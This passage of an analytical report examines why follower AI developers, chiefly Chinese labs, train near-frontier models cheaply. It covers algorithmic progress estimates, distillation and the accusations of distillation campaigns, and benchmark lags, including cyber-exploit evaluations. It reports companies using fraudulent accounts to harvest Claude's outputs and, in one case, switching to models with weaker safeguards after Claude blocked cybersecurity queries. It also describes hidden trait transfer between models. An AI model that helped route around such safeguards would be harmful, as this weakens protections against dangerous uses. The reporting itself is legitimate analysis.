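where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Twelve models from Meta's Llama families supplied k. With k known, the score and compute of any other model give its b, and the rise in b over time is algorithmic progress. Everything then depends on k. Suppose b rises by five points a year. If tenfold compute is worth ten points, those five points equal half a factor of ten, or 3.2 times the compute. If tenfold compute is worth only five points, the same rise equals a full factor of ten. With just twelve models behind k, a range from one to fifty is no surprise.

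*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. It takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line fitted to these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The analysis repeats this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title.

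The individual lines range from 2 times a year to about 30,000. Two of them start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and cover less than eight months. OpenAI's o1 had reached a similar level earlier, but nobody outside the company knows its training compute well enough to include it. The 30,000-fold line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of that compute, and algorithms can hardly have improved tenfold in a week. Such outliers affect the median less than the average. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44 times a year but leaves the median at 16. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200.

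Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high estimates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning, which use so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the old one. Some of the apparent saving in training is therefore a cost shifted to users. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised this problem, and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. The author accepted the last two points as important limitations.

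Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast the cost of matching an existing level of performance falls. A company catching up can learn from the leader and train on its outputs. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI were more interested in progress at the frontier, where a better algorithm substitutes for compute that nobody has yet spent. Epoch AI's main analysis therefore left out models known to be distilled. In an appendix, its researchers tried the simpler method of drawing lines and got a median of about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from 2 to 400 and they considered them unreliable. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for estimating how cheaply a follower can train, and most of the evidence puts it well above threefold a year but doesn't support a precise number.

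The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. GPT-2 and V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design could explain such a gap and suspects that much of it comes from better training data, including data that other models generate.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

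The measured gains may also be so large because some techniques help more as compute grows. If so, a developer with a small budget can learn very little from a yearly rate measured on large models.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tests this by measuring compute-equivalent gain, the compute an old method needs divided by what a new method needs for the same performance. The experiments used small GPT-style models of two sizes. Techniques that the researchers expected to help at any scale, such as a better way of encoding the position of each word, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Techniques they had classified as dependent on scale made the smaller models worse and made roughly no difference to the larger ones. This trend fits that classification, but the experiments did not include models large enough for any of these techniques to show a clear benefit.

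As evidence of the benefit, the paper cites published results on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. On a translation task in 2017, a basic transformer matched the best rival design with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. A larger transformer needed about a fiftieth of the compute of another rival. At very small scales, older designs can still be more efficient. The paper also lists mixture-of-experts as a technique that depends on scale, with the greatest benefits above about 10²³ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts, V3's main source of savings, would therefore help a much smaller project less.

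In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, with different amounts of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending these trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text. The researchers conclude that better algorithms have made training tens of thousands of times as efficient for developers at the frontier, while small developers have gained far less, at a rate closer to the improvement in hardware.

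The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result assumes that the pattern continues up to 100,000 times as much compute. The gain also averages only 2.23 times a year, and the experiments left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI found the argument persuasive but not a "slam-dunk", partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive and puts it into a simple formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithm quality times compute, C = A × T. An extreme form of scale-dependence would be

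C = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With T at 10, raising A from 10 to 100 changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 10. Under the usual formula it would raise capability tenfold. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because compute was growing and those were the methods worth looking for. In that case, scale-dependence is partly a product of past priorities, and researchers short of chips might find improvements that work with less.

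At V3's cost per operation, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $160,000. A company that can spend a few million dollars on a final training run is therefore well within the range where the scale-dependent techniques should work, provided it can also match DeepSeek's engineering. The need for scale mainly disadvantages individuals and small research groups.

### Whether V3 broke the trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost fit an existing decline in training costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that costs had been falling by a factor of about four each year, counting improvements in hardware and engineering as well as algorithms. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model of the same quality should by then have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in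 compute, which raises the expected saving to about eight times. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and V3 a reported $5.6 million, so by this reasoning DeepSeek was on trend at best.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay mainly to defend chip export controls, so his inputs are worth checking. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. Amodei also counted the fall in costs up to the date of his essay, although by his own account V3 came only 7 to 10 months after the American models whose performance it approached. The table uses that shorter gap to show the expected saving under different assumptions.

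| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 is worse by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68× (estimate from Amodei's former team in 2020) | 1.4–1.5× | 2.7–3.1× |
| 3× | 1.9–2.5× | 3.8–5× |
| 4× (Amodei's guess) | 2.2–3.2× | 4.5–6.3× |
| 10× | 3.8–6.8× | 7.7–14× |
| 16× | 5–10× | 10–20× |

At Amodei's rate and with his factor of two, V3 was roughly on trend, or somewhat ahead of it if Sonnet cost close to $50 million. If V3 was instead as good as Sonnet, as DeepSeek's benchmark results roughly suggested, it could have been up to four times cheaper than the trend predicts. Amodei had already argued that Sonnet remained much better at tasks such as real-world coding, but the factor of two is still his own judgement. If that factor is right, V3 is clearly ahead of the trend only at the 2020 rate, and he thought progress had sped up considerably since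 then. MIRI found faster rates for catching up, which suit DeepSeek's position as a follower. At those rates, V3 looks ordinary or even expensive.

Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 was much cheaper to train than the trend predicts. Meta released Llama in July 2024, five months before V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, V3 should have cost about 1.8 times less than Llama, but it cost eleven times less. Llama may be a poor comparison, since it used all its parameters for every token, and a commenter on MIRI's analysis said it was widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with extra compute. But Meta published its GPU-hours and Anthropic did not, so anyone relying on public figures in January 2025 would have seen a much sharper fall in cost than a company with its own unpublished figures. V3 was a large advance on Llama, the best-documented open-weight model, but probably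 an ordinary one on the most efficient American models.

Amodei credited V3's engineering, calling the model the "real innovation" and singling out its handling of the KV cache and its use of mixture-of-experts. R1 impressed him less. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that any company with a strong base model could make rapid progress. R1's later-disclosed cost of $294,000 fits that account. He expected this early period to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

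## Why following a leader costs less

Better algorithms and engineering explain only part of DeepSeek's low costs. The second company to reach a level of performance usually pays less than the first, even with the same methods and chips, because the first has already paid to find out what works.

### What the leader pays to find out

Companies at the frontier have many plausible research directions and must run expensive experiments to learn which work at scale. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can avoid this expense by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how the leader's model behaves, or training on the model's outputs. It also benefits from just knowing that something is possible.

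As an invented example, suppose ten ideas might improve a model, only one works, and each costs $2 million to test. A pioneer trying them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, or $11 million, before a final run costing $5 million. If it also spent $20 million testing ten ideas for another improvement, and none worked, its total is $36 million. A follower can see which improvement the leader achieved and ignore the other. If rumours narrow the ten ideas to three, the follower needs two tests on average and spends $9 million, including the final run. If the leader publishes its method, the follower can go almost straight to the final run.

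Reasoning models followed this pattern. OpenAI's o1 showed that a language model could become much better at mathematics by reasoning at length, but OpenAI didn't publish the training method, so DeepSeek had to find one that worked. DeepSeek then described its method in the first R1 paper, along with two approaches that had failed, so later developers could use the method and avoid the failed approaches. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

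Denain and Wu used company accounts to test whether followers need fewer experiments. If they do, final training runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's and doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

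Even MiniMax is a doubtful example, since its share is high largely because of its video models. Denain and Wu connect the high share to Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected millions of answers from Claude, but Claude's text would have been little help in training a video generator. The share also doesn't measure how much a follower saves, because a company that avoids $10 million of experiments and spends the money on different ones keeps the same share.

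### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a collection of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The developer sends them to the teacher, the model it wants to learn from, and stores the answers. It then removes the bad ones. For mathematics and code it can do this automatically, by checking the final result or running the program. The student model trains on the remaining answers much as it would on any other text. For each token, training tries to reduce

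loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is about 2.3. At 50 per cent, it is about 0.7.

A developer that owns the teacher can do better than an outsider, who usually sees only the token the teacher chose. The owner can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, for example 60 per cent for "so", 30 per cent for "therefore" and 10 per cent for "hence", and can train the student to match them all. The owner can also have the student write its own answers and use the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token. This method, called on-policy distillation, gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

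People also use "distillation" more loosely. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that in this context it means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. This includes uses in which the student never copies an answer, such as when a developer asks the stronger model to invent tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade the student's attempts.

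### Distilling one's own models

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. DeepSeek released six small models with R1, which it made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the examples it had prepared for R1. In the first R1 paper, it also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model scored 47 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when it was instead fine-tuned on the R1 examples.

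Distillation worked much better because the student didn't have to discover good reasoning by trial and error. R1 had already done that, starting from a far larger base model. But the student scored below R1, which reached 79.8 per cent, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek distilled more than ten of its own specialist models into V4, a generalist, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This on-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning phase used for its earlier models. DeepSeek had to pay for all of the specialist models, so this kind of distillation moves costs around inside a company. When a company trains on a rival's outputs instead, the rival bears the cost of the teacher model.

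### The accusations against DeepSeek and others

Soon after R1's release, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on their models' outputs. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denied in exchanges with the referees of its *Nature* paper, published in September 2025, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. Sun found the rebuttal as convincing as could be expected in any publication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that the method was probably good enough without copied examples.

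Those replications are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's reasoning examples. They can't prove that DeepSeek used none, and the company has not published its training data. Its statement also came too early to address the accusations about later models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

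A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September with much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
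| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none reported | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These counts overstate the amount of training data, but by how much is unknown. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. In one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also cover periods that differ too much to rank the companies fairly.

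Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It says some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this because the account records belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in the February report it used the findings to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. Still, OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns, according to Toner.

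### Kimi K3 and the governments' dispute

In April 2026 the White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American AI capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models at coding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. According to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, while Moonshot credited K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture.

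Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation by pointing out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a new frontier model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quoted AI experts who complained of a lack of evidence and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

Xian's timing argument is evidence against the idea that Fable's outputs were the main source of K3's ability, since pre-training alone usually takes weeks or months. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for those outputs. The last stage of training R1 took about 80 hours, so 15 days would have been enough for some fine-tuning on Fable's answers. The argument also doesn't apply to older versions of Claude, which Moonshot could have used for months.

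Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation better than the specific one. Its account of Moonshot's campaign names Opus, an older line of Claude models, as the main target and doesn't mention Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. K3's own answers are also some evidence of distillation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But this could also come from text on the web about Claude or written by Claude. Denain and Wu gave little weight to a similar finding about Z.ai's GLM-5 for that reason.

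In a joint warning on 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported.

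China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and said that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It had replied similarly in July. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the ministry denied the practice while also arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

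The ministry is right that distillation happens in both directions. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the companies used fraudulent accounts. That difference matters for law and trade policy, but the economics are the same because in both cases the student's developer avoids paying to develop the teacher model.

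### How much a rival's outputs add

A good test would train the same base model twice, once with the rival's outputs and once without, with everything else equal. Neither Anthropic's reports nor the replies from DeepSeek and Moonshot include one. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no scores and doesn't describe the experiments. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine how much of any Chinese model's performance came from American models' outputs.

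Given the quantities involved, such data would probably help more in post-training than in pre-training. R1's fine-tuning set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, so "billions of tokens" would be plenty for post-training but a tiny addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, would be only about 1 per cent of that. A company that uses a rival's outputs for post-training therefore still has to pay for a strong base model.

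An older experiment gives another reason for caution. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied data barely covered. Anthropic now claims that copied reasoning improves performance across many tasks, including ones the data didn't target. Both findings could be true, since today's base models are much stronger and long reasoning contains more to learn from than a short answer. DeepSeek's result with the 32-billion-parameter model also shows that distillation can transfer mathematical ability.

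### Whether safety behaviour carries over

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By September it said outright that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It also reported that a distilled model could help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Again it gave no figures or experimental design.

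The claim is plainly right for filters, monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. But refusals are outputs, and a student model can learn them like any others. Gudibande and colleagues tested their models on prompts designed to draw out toxic text and found that training on more of ChatGPT's answers made the output less toxic, because the models had learned to decline the way ChatGPT did.

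A student might also pick up behaviour that nobody can see in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student became fond of owls too. The effect didn't appear when teacher and student started from different base models. A company that trains its own base model and then distils Claude therefore shouldn't expect its model to inherit Claude's caution this way.

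The behaviour that carries over then depends mainly on which answers the developer keeps. A developer collecting solutions to coding problems will gather few refusals and has good reason to delete any it finds. Anthropic's February wording is therefore reasonable for the campaigns it describes, but the unqualified statement in September is too strong as a general rule. The developer can also add its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1, or choose different behaviour altogether. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

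The original model's safeguards can also limit what a follower copies. Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, but the attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### What a follower's bill leaves out

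The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 has a list price of $25 per million output tokens. At that price, a set of answers as large as R1's fine-tuning data would cost about $108,000. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, not counting the research behind it. The follower's accounts would include at most the $108,000, and a table of GPU-hours would not include that purchase.

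V3's published cost excludes DeepSeek's own research and whatever others paid to develop the knowledge DeepSeek started from. Even if DeepSeek never trained on a rival's output, it benefited from published methods and from seeing what the leading models could do. Nobody can put a fair price on that help, because much of it was free to everyone and DeepSeek has given a good deal back by publishing its own methods.

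A follower's costs are the right figure for estimating how many companies could soon match an existing model, because the leader has already done its part of the work. But they are a poor guide to the cost of the next frontier model. A company that wants to overtake the leader will have fewer published training methods to learn from and no stronger model to copy, and will have to pay for more of its own failed experiments.

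## How close low-cost models are to the frontier

People often call a model "near-frontier" without saying how they measured the gap. The clearest measure is the lag, which is how long a follower takes to match a leading model's performance. A gap in benchmark points is harder to interpret because the meaning of a point varies between scales. In late 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 47 on the main index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. On another of the company's indexes the scores were 337 and 368, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi was therefore 28 per cent behind on the first index and 8 per cent behind on the second.

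Claims that a model "matches" the leaders usually mean only that it got similar scores on selected tests. Rankings are also weak evidence, because they can change within months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September because competitors had released newer models.

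### From scores to months

The calculation needs only dated scores on a common scale:

lag = follower's release date − earliest date a leading model scored as high or higher

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to Artificial Analysis scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. A short lag can therefore go with a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly.

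Because the frontier moves in jumps, a model's measured lag depends on which frontier model it is compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months measured from GPT-5 and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

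A lag also grows after release, so measuring it only on release day shows it at its smallest. Sebastian Raschka, the engineer whose figures HeadTopics reported, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day it came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. That lag will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

### General capability

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase is small, and the newer figure covers only five months.

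How Epoch AI defines "significantly better" matters more than that increase. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This test is lenient towards the open-weight model. If that model has to score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares Chinese models with American ones and usually finds longer lags. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

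probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek V4-Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

CAISI's most recent overall result is in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, which found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In May, CAISI had placed V4-Pro level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, also found them behind American ones (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

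DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks in its report, V4-Pro looked closer than that, performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, as DeepSeek's does. But CAISI committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance, and its published results include benchmarks on which V4-Pro did well.

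### Cyber capability

CAISI's newest assessment, from September 2026, covers only cybersecurity. It rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. These researchers, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) without human help. They had first seen this ability in Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the two models may not be equally capable. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

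Kimi K3 has a measured gap in scores with the frontier, but no estimate of its lag in months. In July, a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

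The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes called these results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

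UK AISI's own measurement, published earlier that month in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On "The Last Ones", a long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even at release. The four-to-seven-month range therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

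UK AISI warned against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. It also said it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A separate study by Lyptus Research found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about 5.7 months on 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured a model's ability by the length of the tasks it could solve, based on how long they would take a human expert. It found that this length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

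### Why lags look shorter or longer than they are

A developer that picks its own benchmarks can easily make its model look closer to the leaders. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI built its own benchmark, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on it, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train for its specific problems.

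Training models to do well on public benchmarks probably explains part of these differences. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also says its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason, and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

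Saturated tests, on which every good model scores close to 100 per cent, also hide differences between models. On one set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 95.0, but on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. Averaging several saturated tests with one hard test makes the trailing model look closer than it is on difficult work.

The measured gap can vary widely with the choice of test. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that Llama 3.1 405B was the model that did so.

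Other problems make lags look longer than they are. A prompt or agent program designed around the leader's model can lower a follower's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Testers who rent an open-weight model from an outside provider may also get a badly configured copy. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published results, so a bad configuration is unlikely to explain the longer lags it found. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

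Unreliability over long tasks is harder to classify. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98 per cent of the time completes the whole attack in about 52 per cent of attempts, but at 95 per cent a step it completes only 19 per cent. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. A long-task lag may overstate how far behind a model is in knowledge of cybersecurity, but it is the more relevant measure for someone who wants the whole attack carried out.

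### Low cost, open weights and Chinese origin

None of these lags directly measures how far low-cost models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open-weight with closed models, and CAISI mostly compares Chinese with American ones. Low-cost, open-weight and Chinese models overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and, where their training compute can be estimated, fairly cheap to train. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave one reason for the overlap, finding that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Epoch AI's data include enough exceptions to distinguish the three categories.

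| Model | Country | Weights | Release | Estimated training FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | closed | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

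Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about one-eleventh of the estimated compute. This is better evidence about low-cost training than any of the average lags, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used a similar amount of compute to the Chinese open-weight models but scored five to seven points lower, so a small training run doesn't guarantee near-frontier performance. American origin doesn't guarantee it either. According to Raschka's figures, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.

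V4-Pro is the best single case because DeepSeek published enough to estimate its pre-training cost at roughly $16 million, and two governments then tested it. It was about eight months behind the frontier overall and at least five months behind on cyber. Evaluators measured the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but not their training costs, so their shorter or longer lags can't simply be added to the evidence on low-cost training.

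### Cheap to train and cheap to use

A low training cost doesn't guarantee a low price for users, who pay for the computation that runs the model plus the seller's margin. Kimi K3's list prices are higher than those of some American models. In its first evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on cost too, although DeepSeek was already famous for cheap training.

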